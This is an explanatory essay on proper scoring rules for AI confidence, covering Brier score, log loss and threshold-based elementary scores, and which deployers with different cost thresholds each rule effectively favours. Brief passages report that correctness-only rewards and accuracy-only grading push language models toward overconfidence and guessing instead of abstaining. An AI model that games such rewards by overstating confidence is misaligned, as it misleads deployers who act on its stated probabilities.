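# Which decision makers a confidence training objective implicitly serves

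## What does a deployer do with an AI system's stated confidence?

Many AI systems attach a probability to their outputs. For example, a language model may report an 85% chance that its answer is correct, and an image classifier may report a 3% chance that a scan shows a tumour. The probability a system states for a yes-or-no event, very often the event "my answer is correct", is its *confidence*, written q. Developers train systems to state confidence using a *scoring rule*, a formula that compares the stated probability with what happened and returns a penalty. Several scoring rules are in common use. The good ones all give the lowest expected penalty to an honest probability, but they differ in which wrong probabilities they penalise most, and this difference affects the people who later rely on the confidence.

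Most people who see an AI system's stated confidence use it only to decide whether to act. They compare it with a cut-off and act if the confidence is higher. A *deployer* is any person, firm or program that does this, and the cut-off is the deployer's *threshold*, written θ.

Suppose three deployers use the same language model. A brainstorming tool shows its users any suggestion with confidence above 20%. A support desk sends the model's reply straight to the customer above 70%, and otherwise hands the question to an employee. A clinic acts on the model's answer only above 98%. When the model answers with confidence 0.75, the brainstorming tool and the support desk use the answer and the clinic throws it away. (Throwing an answer away for low confidence, like a model's declining to answer at all, is *abstention*.)

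The spread between those thresholds is realistic. Customers of Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, choose how high a similarity score must be to count as a match. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* recommends 99% for police and public-safety work, with a human reviewing the matches, but accepts that 80% may be enough for a personal photo collection. A program can also apply the threshold. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a program lets a small model make scoring decisions in educational assessment and passes a decision to a larger, more expensive model when the small model's confidence is too low. The best cut-off was 0.77 for the Claude models and 0.80 for the GPT models. With Claude, only 7% of decisions went to the large model, and the total cost was 76% lower than using the large model for every decision.

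### From costs to a threshold

A threshold is a compressed statement of what two kinds of mistake cost. Say that acting on a wrong answer costs the deployer C, that failing to act on a correct answer costs M, and that the right choice costs nothing. If the deployer takes the confidence q at face value, then

- acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C,
- not acting has an expected cost of q × M.

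Acting is cheaper when (1 − q)C < qM, which rearranges to

q > C / (C + M).

The right-hand side is θ, which equals 0.9 when C = 9 and M = 1. At a confidence of 0.85, the expected loss is 1.35 from acting and 0.85 from holding back, so the deployer holds back. At 0.95, the expected losses are 0.45 and 0.95, so the deployer acts.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so one can also work out the ratio from the threshold. The clinic's 98% means that acting on a wrong answer is 49 times as bad as ignoring a right one. The ratio is a little over two for the support desk and a quarter for the brainstorming tool, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds and missing a good one is the greater loss. A deployer like that is right to act on things that are probably false. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example in which a false alarm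 has a loss of 20, a miss has a loss of 80 and the event has probability 0.30. The expected loss is 14 from acting and 24 from holding back, so acting is the better decision even though the event has a 70% chance of not happening.

Assuming that right choices carry no loss does not change the form of the formula. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula from four separate payoffs, for trusting or not trusting an answer that is right or wrong. C becomes the difference in payoff between trusting and not trusting a wrong answer, and M becomes that difference for a right answer.

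An exam with negative marking sets a threshold in the same way. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose telling a model that it will get one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining, and a stated penalty for an error. With penalties of 1, 3 and 9, answering is worthwhile when the model's confidence is above 50%, 75% and 90% respectively. The appropriate penalty depends on the use. In their example, an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

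Meteorologists worked most of this out long ago. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces their "cost-loss model" back to Ångström in 1922, and Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, credits Murphy's studies from 1966 and 1977 with a framework that forecasters still use. In the model, a user can pay C for protection against bad weather, or go without and lose L if it comes. Protection is worth buying when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. This is the same threshold as before. Needless protection wastes C, and going without it when bad weather comes costs L − C more than buying it would have, so substituting M = L − C into the formula above gives C/L.

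The measured cost-loss ratios that Richardson collects are low: 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Protection costs little compared with a ruined crop, so users of weather forecasts act even when the chance of damage is small. The clinic is at the other end of the scale because the serious harm there comes from acting. AI weather forecasting uses the same cost-loss model: *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model of that name, evaluates the forecasts by their value to users with different ratios.

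### The loss of one threshold user

To put the three deployers on one scale, divide each one's costs by C + M, so that the two costs add up to 1. Acting on a wrong answer then costs C/(C + M), which is θ itself, and failing to act on a right one costs 1 − θ. Write y = 1 if the answer is correct and y = 0 if it is not. The *elementary score* at threshold θ is

- θ, if the deployer acts (q > θ) and y = 0,
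- 1 − θ, if the deployer does not act (q ≤ θ) and y = 1,
- 0 otherwise.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) defines the score in this form and interprets it as regret, the gap between what the user got and what an all-knowing user would have got. The clinic's score is 0.98 when it acts on a wrong answer and 0.02 when it discards a right one; the support desk's scores for the same errors are 0.70 and 0.30.

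A deployer's loss depends little on the size of the error in q. For example, an answer might have a true probability of being correct, p, of 0.75. If the model states 0.95, none of the three deployers acts differently, so none loses anything. If it states 0.65, a much smaller error, the support desk withholds a reply it should have sent. The expected loss from withholding is 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225, and from sending it would have been 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175. The desk's *excess loss*, the expected loss above what it would have been had the model stated the true probability, is therefore 0.05, which is exactly the distance from p to the desk's threshold of 0.70. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) uses the same measure for a model that predicts hazards, and concludes that the average error of a model's probabilities does not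 determine what its user loses.

### Scoring rules and calibration

A developer seldom knows the thresholds of everyone who will use a model, and so needs a penalty based on the stated confidence itself. At minimum, this penalty should favor honest forecasts. A scoring rule is *proper* if its expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability, and *strictly proper* if it is lowest only then. Under an improper rule, the forecaster has to choose between an honest forecast and one that scores well. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) discusses this conflict as the "forecaster's dilemma".

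The *Brier score* is the squared difference between confidence and outcome, (q − y)². A confidence of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p, so the rule is strictly proper.

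*Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. At 80% confidence, the loss is 0.22 if the answer is right and 1.61 if it is wrong. Like the Brier score, log loss is strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more. A wrong answer at 99% confidence has a log loss of 4.61, compared with a Brier score of 0.98, and at 100% confidence the log loss is infinite.

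The elementary score is proper but not strictly proper. For an answer with p = 0.8, the support desk's expected score is 0.14 whether the model states 0.71 or 0.99.

A set of forecasts is *calibrated* when its probabilities match how often the forecasts turn out true, so that 80% of the cases given 80% are true. Deployers depend on calibration because the derivation of the threshold treated q as the actual probability of being right. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state formally in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that, with a calibrated model, the best threshold is the relative harm of the errors. If answers marked 98% are right only 90% of the time, the clinic can't rely on its calculation until someone corrects the stated probabilities.

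Calibration is not enough. The usual measure of miscalibration, *expected calibration error*, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Subramani and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time and attaches 0.5 to every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is no use to any of the three deployers, because the brainstorming tool shows everything and the other two never act. If the model instead attached 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one, its calibration error would rise to 0.25, yet the support desk could sort its replies perfectly. The clinic would still never act. The Brier score is better for the informative confidences (0.0625) than for the constant one (0.25), as it should be.

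### A reward for correctness alone

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning with a very plain reward: the model produces an answer, a checker compares it with the known solution, and the model receives 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Let the model also state a confidence q. Then

expected reward = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

change in expected reward when q changes = 0.

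If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, a model that states 1% confidence gets the same reward as one that states 100%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a model this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several paragraphs. The model answered 63.0% of them correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37 and a Brier score of 0.37. A model that claimed complete certainty every time would be expected to have the same error and score, since 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. The model was already badly overconfident before this training, and nothing in the reward corrected that.

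The problem is worse if q is the probability that the model picks an option, rather than a number it writes down. Suppose there are two options, the model picks A with probability q, and A is right with probability p. The expected reward is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which increases with q when p is above one half, so the best policy is to always pick A. *SanSi* (2026) gives the argument for any number of options, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) concludes that a model trained this way should be overconfident. The remedy is to include a proper scoring rule for q in the reward, which requires the developer to choose one.

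### Training a model and grading it

Scoring rules have two uses that are easy to confuse because the same formulas appear in both. One is training, where an optimiser works out how the penalty would change if the model's confidence moved slightly, and adjusts the model accordingly. The elementary score is nearly useless for this because it is flat on both sides of the threshold, so a small change in confidence almost never changes it. The Brier score and log loss are smooth, which Flores and colleagues give as the main reason practitioners train with them.

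Grading means averaging the penalty over a test set to judge a finished model or choose between several. The penalty no longer needs to be smooth, so a deployer who knows its own threshold can use the elementary score at that threshold. In practice most researchers use accuracy. Flores and colleagues had a language model go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found accuracy in more than half of the papers from two of them, against under 15% for the Brier score and under 5% for log loss. Accuracy equals one minus twice the average elementary score at θ = 0.5, so it implicitly serves a deployer with that threshold, for whom both errors are equally bad.

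The usual accuracy score counts "I don't know" as a failure, so it penalises a language model no more for a wrong answer than for abstaining. This makes both C and the threshold zero, which is too low a threshold even for the brainstorming tool. Kalai and colleagues argue that such grading therefore rewards guessing. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the answers wrong and GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

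A deployer who dislikes a grade can compute another one, but it is harder to undo the training, which shapes the confidence that every deployer uses. Even a sound scoring rule can put its weight on errors that don't affect a given deployer. Suppose a model states 0.60 for an answer whose true probability is 0.40, and 0.99 for another whose true probability is 0.97. The excess Brier loss is 0.04 on the first answer and 0.0004 on the second, a hundred times less. Yet the first error changes no decision by any of the three deployers, while the second leads the clinic to act when it should have held back. Every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of elementary scores over all thresholds, and the 0.04 comes from thresholds between 40% and 60%. It is a real loss for deployers with thresholds in that range, but none of these three has one.

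## Why is every proper scoring rule a weighted sum over thresholds?

Write Sθ(q, y) for the elementary score at threshold θ, and S(q, y) for any scoring rule a developer might use. If S is proper, then

S(q, y) = ∫₀¹ Sθ(q, y) w(θ) dθ

for some weight function w that is never negative. The integral is a sum over all thresholds between 0 and 1, and w(θ) sets how much each one counts. The result also runs the other way: any nonnegative w gives a proper scoring rule, as long as the integral is finite. The rule is strictly proper exactly when w puts some weight on every interval of thresholds, however short.

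*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the formula's conditions in full. The formula assumes that a perfect forecast gets zero penalty. If a rule gives it a nonzero penalty, subtracting that penalty doesn't change how forecasts compare. The penalty must be finite, though it may be infinite when a confidence of exactly 0% or 100% turns out wrong, and it can't jump at those two ends. The weight function w may contain spikes, each putting positive weight on a single threshold. The elementary score is a proper rule of this kind, with all its weight at one θ.

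### Weights give a proper rule

This half of the proof is short. Take a deployer with threshold θ and an answer whose true probability of being right is p. The expected elementary score is

- θ(1 − p) if q is above θ, because the deployer acts,
- (1 − θ)p if it isn't, because the deployer holds back.

A deployer acts when the reported confidence q exceeds a threshold θ. If the true probability is p, acting has the lower expected loss when p > θ, so the deployer does best when q is on the same side of θ as p. Reporting q = p guarantees this for every θ. It therefore minimizes each deployer's expected loss, and also any sum of those losses with nonnegative weights.

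Suppose the model states 0.60 when p is 0.40. Every deployer with a threshold strictly between the two makes the worse choice. If w puts positive weight on that interval, stating 0.60 has a higher expected penalty than stating 0.40. With no weight there, the two forecasts tie, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. A negative weight would let a forecaster lower the expected penalty by misleading those deployers.

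### A proper rule gives weights

The other half of the argument starts with an arbitrary proper rule and uses a convex function to find its weights. The computer scientist John McCarthy published this idea in 1956, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971.

If the true probability is p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

p S(q, 1) + (1 − p) S(q, 0).

Hold q fixed and plot this against p. The result is a straight line from S(q, 0) on the left to S(q, 1) on the right, and each possible q has its own line. Because the rule is proper, the lowest line at any point p is the one for q = p. The lower edge of a family of straight lines is always concave (it bends downwards, like an arch). Call its height −φ(p), so that φ is convex. The line for q touches this edge at p = q and never goes below it, so it is the tangent at that point. Reading off the height of the tangent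 at p = 0 and p = 1 gives back the two penalties:

S(q, y) = φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(y − q).

This is *Savage's form*, in the notation of *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023). The penalty is the vertical gap, at the outcome y, between the convex function φ and its tangent at q. If perfect forecasts receive no penalty, φ(y) is zero, but keeping it in the formula lets us add any straight line to φ without changing the rule.

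How large the gap gets depends on how sharply φ curves on the way from q to y, and the second derivative φ″ measures that. Integrating by parts,

- S(q, 0) = ∫ θ φ″(θ) dθ, from θ = 0 to θ = q,
- S(q, 1) = ∫ (1 − θ) φ″(θ) dθ, from θ = q to θ = 1.

When the answer is wrong, each deployer with a threshold θ below q has acted and loses θ. When the answer is right, each deployer with a threshold of q or more has held back and loses 1 − θ. The two integrals add up exactly these losses, weighting each threshold by φ″(θ), so w = φ″. This weight can't be negative because φ is convex, and it has a spike wherever φ has a corner.

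### Finding the weights of a given rule

For a smooth rule there is a quicker method. Raise q very slightly, and the only deployers who switch from holding back to acting are those with thresholds right at q. If the answer is wrong, each of them now loses q. If it is right, each saves 1 − q. Therefore

- slope of S(q, 0) = q w(q),
- slope of S(q, 1) = −(1 − q) w(q).

For a proper rule, dividing the first slope by q and the second by −(1 − q) gives the same number, which is the weight. The absolute error |q − y| is not proper because its slopes, 1 and −1, give 1/q and 1/(1 − q), which are equal only at q = 1/2. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that, of all the powers of the absolute error, only the square is proper.

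For the Brier score both divisions give w = 2. Integrating the elementary scores with that weight recovers the rule:

- wrong answer: ∫ 2θ dθ from 0 to q = q²,
- right answer: ∫ 2(1 − θ) dθ from q to 1 = (1 − q)².

For log loss they give w(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which counts extreme thresholds most, and one factor cancels in each integral:

- wrong answer: ∫ dθ/(1 − θ) from 0 to q = −ln(1 − q),
- right answer: ∫ dθ/θ from q to 1 = −ln q.

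In Savage's form, the two rules come from φ(t) = t² and φ(t) = t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t), whose second derivatives are the same two weight functions.

### Who proved what

The convex function dates at least to McCarthy's 1956 paper on measuring the value of information, and Gneiting and Raftery name the theorem after both McCarthy and Savage. Buja and colleagues trace the slope condition for smooth rules to Shuford, Albert and Massengill's *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966). Shuford, Albert and Massengill wanted to score tests where students report probabilities so that a student maximises the expected score only by reporting honestly. Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities contains the convex-function form that now carries his name. He read the threshold as a rate of substitution, according to Flores and colleagues, who credit Schervish with seeing that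 the integral runs over two-action decisions with different cost ratios. Schervish's paper, *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), also contains the theorem in a form that doesn't require smooth rules.

Buja and colleagues treat the weights w as something a statistician can design, by concentrating them around the thresholds that matter for a given problem. In a report that became a journal article in 2007, Gneiting and Raftery made Savage's form rigorous and extended its link with convex functions to forecasts of any kind of outcome. They also showed that the rigorous version covers more rules than Schervish's theorem does. Schervish had suggested that his theorem generalised Savage's, which was fair given that Savage himself called his representation "figurative".

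Ehm and colleagues show that no simpler set of building blocks exists, because once the overall scale is fixed, no elementary score is an average of two other proper rules. They also prove similar theorems for forecasts of quantities, such as wind speed.

### A factor of two

Sources for these results give different weights for the same rule, and most of the differences are a factor of two.

| Source | Loss from wrongly acting / wrongly holding back | Weight for the Brier score |
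|---|---|---|
| Ehm and colleagues | θ / 1 − θ | 2 |
| Dimitriadis and colleagues | 2θ / 2(1 − θ) | 1 |
| Buja and colleagues | θ / 1 − θ | 1 |
| Flores and colleagues | θ / 1 − θ | 1 in the theorem, 2 in the appendix proof |

The first two rows agree, since doubling the losses halves the weight. The other two are not quite consistent. Suppose a model states 100% for an answer that is wrong. Its Brier score is 1. Every deployer acts and loses its own θ, which averages one half over uniformly spread thresholds. With these losses, the uniform average is half the Brier score, although Flores and colleagues state that the two are equal. Their own proof correctly concludes that the Brier score is twice the average, and their theorem for log loss needs no correction. Reid and Williamson (2018), in *Composite Binary Losses*, avoid the problem by pairing a weight of 1 with half the squared error.

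The factor doesn't affect how models rank, because it multiplies every model's score equally. It does matter when a training objective adds a Brier term to another term, or when someone compares scores from different papers. The sign in Gneiting and Raftery also needs care. They treat scores as rewards and print the weight as *minus* the second derivative of their convex function, but their own log-loss example requires a plus.

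### What a wrong confidence costs each deployer

The support desk's excess loss of 0.05, for a stated 0.65 and a true 0.75, is one case of a general formula. If p and q are on the same side of θ, the deployer does what it would have done with the true probability, and loses nothing extra. If q is above θ and p is below, it acts when it should have held back, and the difference in expected loss is

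θ(1 − p) − (1 − θ)p = θ − p.

If p is above and q is below, the same subtraction the other way round gives p − θ. So

excess loss at θ = |p − θ| if θ lies between p and q, and 0 otherwise.

Plotted against the threshold, this loss forms a right triangle that rises from zero at the true probability p to |p − q| at the stated confidence q. Deployers with thresholds close to p lose little by choosing wrongly, because the two actions were almost equally good for them. Deployers with thresholds between p and q, just short of q, lose the most.

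A scoring rule's excess loss is the weighted area of the triangle. For the Brier score the weight is 2 everywhere, and the triangle has base and height |p − q|, so

excess Brier score = 2 × ½ × |p − q| × |p − q| = (p − q)².

This agrees with the direct calculation from the definition. A stated 0.60 with a true 0.40 gives a triangle of area 0.02 and an excess Brier score of 0.04. For log loss the weighted area works out as

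p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The same error of 0.60 for 0.40 costs 0.081 under log loss, and stating 0.99 for a true 0.97 costs 0.013. The first error is about six times as bad as the second, whereas the Brier score makes it a hundred times as bad. The triangles are the same in both cases and only the weights differ.

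Reid and Williamson give the general version in terms of Savage's form. The excess loss is the gap, at p, between φ and its tangent at q. This gap is called a *Bregman divergence*. Buja and colleagues show that when the error is small and w is smooth, the excess loss is close to ½ w(p)(q − p)². So for small errors, every smooth proper rule behaves like squared error with a multiplier that depends on p.

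### From decisions to scoring rules

We can also start from a decision and build a scoring rule. Suppose a deployer has a list of actions, each with a loss for either outcome, and takes the action that would be best if the stated probability q were the true one. The penalty for stating q is the loss that results. This scoring rule is proper because stating the true probability p leads to the action with the lowest expected loss, so no other stated probability can have a lower expected penalty.

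Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of Alice deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If she carries it, she loses 1 in rain and 2 in dry weather. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 in rain and 0 in dry weather. She should therefore take it when her probability of rain is above 2/5. She loses at least 1 in rain either way, so that loss doesn't affect her choice. Subtracting it leaves a loss of 2 for carrying the umbrella on a dry day and 3 for getting wet without it. Dividing these by their sum gives 2/5 and 3/5, the two penalties of the elementary score at θ = 0.4, so her remaining loss is five times that score.

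Adding more actions only adds thresholds. Say the support desk has three options. Passing the question to an employee always costs 3. Sending the model's reply with a warning costs 1 if the reply is right and 5 if it is wrong, and sending it without a warning costs 0 if it is right and 10 if it is wrong. Sending the reply with a warning has the lowest expected cost when confidence is between 1/2 and 5/6, and sending it without a warning has the lowest above 5/6. The scoring rule for this desk has a weight of 4 at the first threshold and 6 at the second. As a check, a wrong reply without a warning costs 7 more than passing the question on, and 4 × 1/2 + 6 × 5/6 = 7.

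Levinstein shows that when it isn't yet clear which decision will come up, the weight on a threshold is the probability of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the expected stakes, where the stakes are the sum of the two losses, C + M. Suppose a support desk makes 99% of the decisions that rely on a model, with $10 at stake in each, and a clinic makes the other 1%, with $5,000 at stake in each. The desk's threshold gets a weight of 9.9 and the clinic's gets 50, so a rule built for these two customers would mostly serve the clinic.

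The Brier score is exactly right for someone who is offered a ticket that pays $2 if the event happens, at a price drawn uniformly between $0 and $2. Every threshold is equally likely and the stakes are always $2, so every threshold has weight 2.

All this depends on assuming that neither the confidence nor the action changes whether the event happens, and that nobody values a particular confidence for its own sake. Levinstein makes both assumptions explicitly.

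### Is accuracy only good for decisions?

Levinstein is mainly addressing a debate in philosophy. According to *accuracy-first* epistemology, how good a set of beliefs is, as beliefs, depends only on how close they are to the truth. James Joyce, a philosopher, has used this idea to argue that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. He argues that for any set of degrees of belief that breaks these laws, there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate however the world turns out.

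The argument works only if we measure inaccuracy with a strictly proper rule, and it is hard to say why closeness to the truth should require one. Absolute error looks just as natural, but it can favour a person who gives every possible outcome a probability of zero. For example, someone draws a ball at random from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball comes out, a person who gave each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, while a person who gave each colour a probability of zero has a total error of 1.

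Levinstein avoids the difficulty by tying the value of accuracy to its practical use. By Schervish's theorem, someone who values a belief by the decisions it is likely to inform will have a proper rule, and a strictly proper one if any threshold might come up. The same approach explains why different people should use different rules. Suppose Alice thinks her baseball team has a 50% chance of winning tonight. She can find out who is pitching, which will move her to 75% or 25%, or she can take a 20% chance of learning the result. The first option has a lower expected penalty under the Brier score (0.1875 against 0.2), while the second has a slightly lower one under log loss (about 0.55 against 0.56). The theorem explains the disagreement. Learning the result helps with every decision, but moving to 75% or 25% doesn't help with a decision whose threshold is 90%.

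An accuracy-first philosopher can object that this defence of proper rules isn't purely epistemic. Joyce intends his argument to avoid practical considerations, whereas on Levinstein's account it matters very little whether someone is right about a question nobody will ever act on, such as whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd. That seems wrong if truth is worth having for its own sake. Levinstein doesn't claim to refute this objection. He allows that a purely epistemic defence may exist, but replies that his measure still has some claim to be epistemic because it assigns a value to a belief before anyone knows what the belief will be used for.

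I think the objection is a fair one about why accuracy matters, but it leaves the weights alone.

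## Which deployers do the Brier score and log loss favour?

To make the weight functions easier to read, the table below totals them over ranges of thresholds. It covers the Brier score, log loss, the error rate (one minus accuracy) and the *spherical score*. Like the Brier score and log loss, the spherical score is strictly proper. Its reward is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, divided by r = √(q² + (1 − q)²). *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the score's weight function as 1/r³.

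| Thresholds | Error rate | Spherical score | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.40 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 2.31 |
| 0.999 to 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | infinite |

All four measures are symmetric around 0.5, so the figures for thresholds below 0.5 mirror those shown here. The first three each have a total weight of 2 over the whole scale, so their columns are directly comparable. The error rate puts all its weight on the threshold 0.5. Merkle and Steyvers point out in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (2013) that it is the limiting case of a rule whose weight is concentrated ever more tightly around 0.5. The Brier score gives 80% of its weight to thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9, and only 1% to thresholds above 0.99. The spherical score puts even more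 of its weight near the middle.

Log loss, by contrast, spreads its weight uniformly on the log-odds scale, so the total weight between two thresholds is the difference in their log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)). Since θ/(1 − θ) equals C/M, the ratio between the costs of the two errors, every doubling of the cost ratio adds the same weight, 0.69. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 takes the ratio from 1 to 9, raising it to 0.99 takes the ratio to 99, and raising it to 0.999 takes the ratio to 999. Each step multiplies the ratio by roughly ten, so each further "nine" adds about as much weight as the whole range from 0.5 to 0.9.

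The last entry is infinite because there is no limit to the number of nines. When the answer is wrong, each extra nine of confidence leads another group of deployers with very high thresholds to act on it. They lose almost 1 each, which adds about 2.30 to the log loss. The penalty for a right answer stays finite because a deployer who held back loses only 1 − θ, which shrinks as fast as the weight grows.

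Flores and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the Brier score suits moderate trade-offs between the two errors and that log loss is better when the trade-offs are often extreme.

### A case where the two rules disagree

Suppose two models each have a 0.60 probability of answering correctly on half the questions in a test set and a 0.98 probability on the other half. Model A states confidences of 0.60 and 0.90, respectively, and Model B states 0.70 and 0.98. Each model's stated confidence matches the true probability on only one half.

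The excess Brier scores are

- A: ½ × (0.98 − 0.90)² = 0.0032,
- B: ½ × (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.0050.

The excess log losses, from the Kullback–Leibler formula, are

- A: ½ × [0.98 ln(0.98/0.90) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.10)] ≈ 0.0256,
- B: ½ × [0.60 ln(0.60/0.70) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.30)] ≈ 0.0113.

A has the better Brier score, but B's log loss is less than half of A's. Their error rates are the same, since all four confidences are above 0.5.

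On a large test set, A and B have Brier scores of about 0.133 and 0.135, and log losses of about 0.411 and 0.397. The gaps look small because both models share the loss that even perfect confidences would incur. The Brier score favours A and log loss favours B, and more data would not remove this disagreement, though someone reading the scores off a leaderboard could easily mistake it for noise.

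Each model hurts a different group of deployers. Model A understates its confidence in its better answers, so a deployer with a threshold between 0.90 and 0.98 rejects answers it should use. At a threshold of 0.95, the excess loss is 0.03 on half the questions, or 0.015 on average. Model B overstates its confidence in its weaker answers, so a deployer with a threshold between 0.60 and 0.70 acts when it should hold back. At a threshold of 0.65, the average excess loss is 0.025. No other deployer loses from using either model, so the three deployers from earlier, with thresholds of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.98, could pick either one.

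B's error has the larger triangle, with an area of 0.0050 against A's 0.0032. The Brier score multiplies both areas by 2, so A scores better. Log loss multiplies B's area by about 4.5 on average and A's by about 16, so B scores better. Choosing between the two scores here therefore means choosing between the deployers near 0.65 and those near 0.95. Training under the two rules might still produce the same model, since a model flexible enough to state every true probability would get the best expected score under both.

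### Equal weight on what scale?

The Brier score treats all deployers equally on the scale used so far. But that scale divides the harm from each deployer's errors by C + M, which assumes that the two errors together are equally bad for every deployer. A missed right answer then counts as 0.80 for the brainstorming tool and 0.02 for the clinic, so it matters forty times as much to the brainstorming tool, which is a strange thing to assume about a clinic.

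Suppose instead that a right answer is worth 1 to everyone. A deployer with threshold t must then lose t/(1 − t) when it acts on a wrong one, which comes to 49 for the clinic. (The exam with negative marking from earlier uses this scale, with one point for every correct answer.) Every loss is now the elementary score divided by 1 − t. To leave the scoring rule unchanged, the weight has to be multiplied by the same factor:

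- Brier score: (1 − t) × 2 = 2(1 − t),
- log loss: (1 − t) × 1/(t(1 − t)) = 1/t.

One could also fix the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and let the value of a right one vary. The weights then become 2t for the Brier score and 1/(1 − t) for log loss. The totals for the same ranges follow.

| Thresholds | Brier, right answer worth 1 | Log loss, right answer worth 1 | Brier, wrong answer costs 1 | Log loss, wrong answer costs 1 |
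|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 1.61 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.095 | 0.17 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0090 | 0.018 | 2.30 |

When a right answer is worth 1, log loss no longer gives roughly equal weight to each extra nine in the threshold. It gives the range from 0.5 to 0.9 about six times the weight of the range from 0.9 to 0.99, and the Brier score gives almost no weight to thresholds above 0.9. The two rules are unchanged and rank every pair of models as before, because only the size of the loss that each unit of weight multiplies is different.

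Whether model A or model B does the greater harm to a single user depends on how the users' payoffs are scaled. With C + M = 1, B's worst-off user has a threshold just under 0.70 and an average excess loss of almost 0.05, while A's worst-off user has a threshold of 0.90 and an average excess loss of 0.04. If a right answer is instead worth 1 to both users, their average excess losses become about 0.17 for B's user and 0.40 for A's.

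Medical statisticians have argued over the same choice. *Decision curve analysis*, a method for judging diagnostic models, plots *net benefit* against the threshold t. Net benefit is the share of patients who are ill and get treated, minus t/(1 − t) times the share who are healthy and get treated. On this scale, a right action is worth 1. Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit equals the share of patients who are ill, minus the average elementary score divided by 1 − t. They think the original scale makes more sense for averaging over patients. In prostate cancer screening, patients may agree on the value of survival, and so on the harm of an untreated cancer, but disagree on how bad the side effects of treatment are. A patient who minds the side effects more also gains less, on balance, from being treated when ill. In the weather model's terms, L is fixed and C varies, and since C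 + M = L, the sum of the two error costs is fixed too.

The argument assumes that treatment burdens the healthy and the ill alike and that a missed case does the same harm in every scenario. Flores and colleagues list these assumptions as a limitation. Neither is obviously true for deployers of a language model. A wrong answer that a clinic acts on probably does far more damage than any mistake in a brainstorming session, so even the total stakes differ between deployers.

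A developer who wants to weight all thresholds equally, with a right answer worth 1 at each, needs a third rule, which has w(t) = 1/(1 − t) on the original scale. Its penalty is 1 − q for a right answer and −q − ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Flores and colleagues derive this rule by averaging net benefit over thresholds, although their printed theorem reverses the sign of the right-answer penalty.

A statement such as "the Brier score serves all deployers equally" is therefore incomplete without a scale. A comparison between two rules doesn't depend on the scale, because the rescaling factor cancels. At a threshold t, the ratio of log loss's weight to the Brier score's is 1/(2t(1 − t)), which is 2 at a threshold of 0.5, about 5.6 at 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. Relative to the Brier score, log loss favours deployers with extreme thresholds, whatever their stakes.

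### The dispute over extremes

Reinhard Selten, an economist and Nobel laureate, thought it unreasonable to give extreme thresholds that much weight. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote his 1998 objection that log loss implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously", and that giving zero probability to something merely very improbable is "an unforgivable sin". Selten called this value judgment unacceptable. His concern about zero probabilities comes up in practice, since one of the solar-flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compare has an infinite average log loss.

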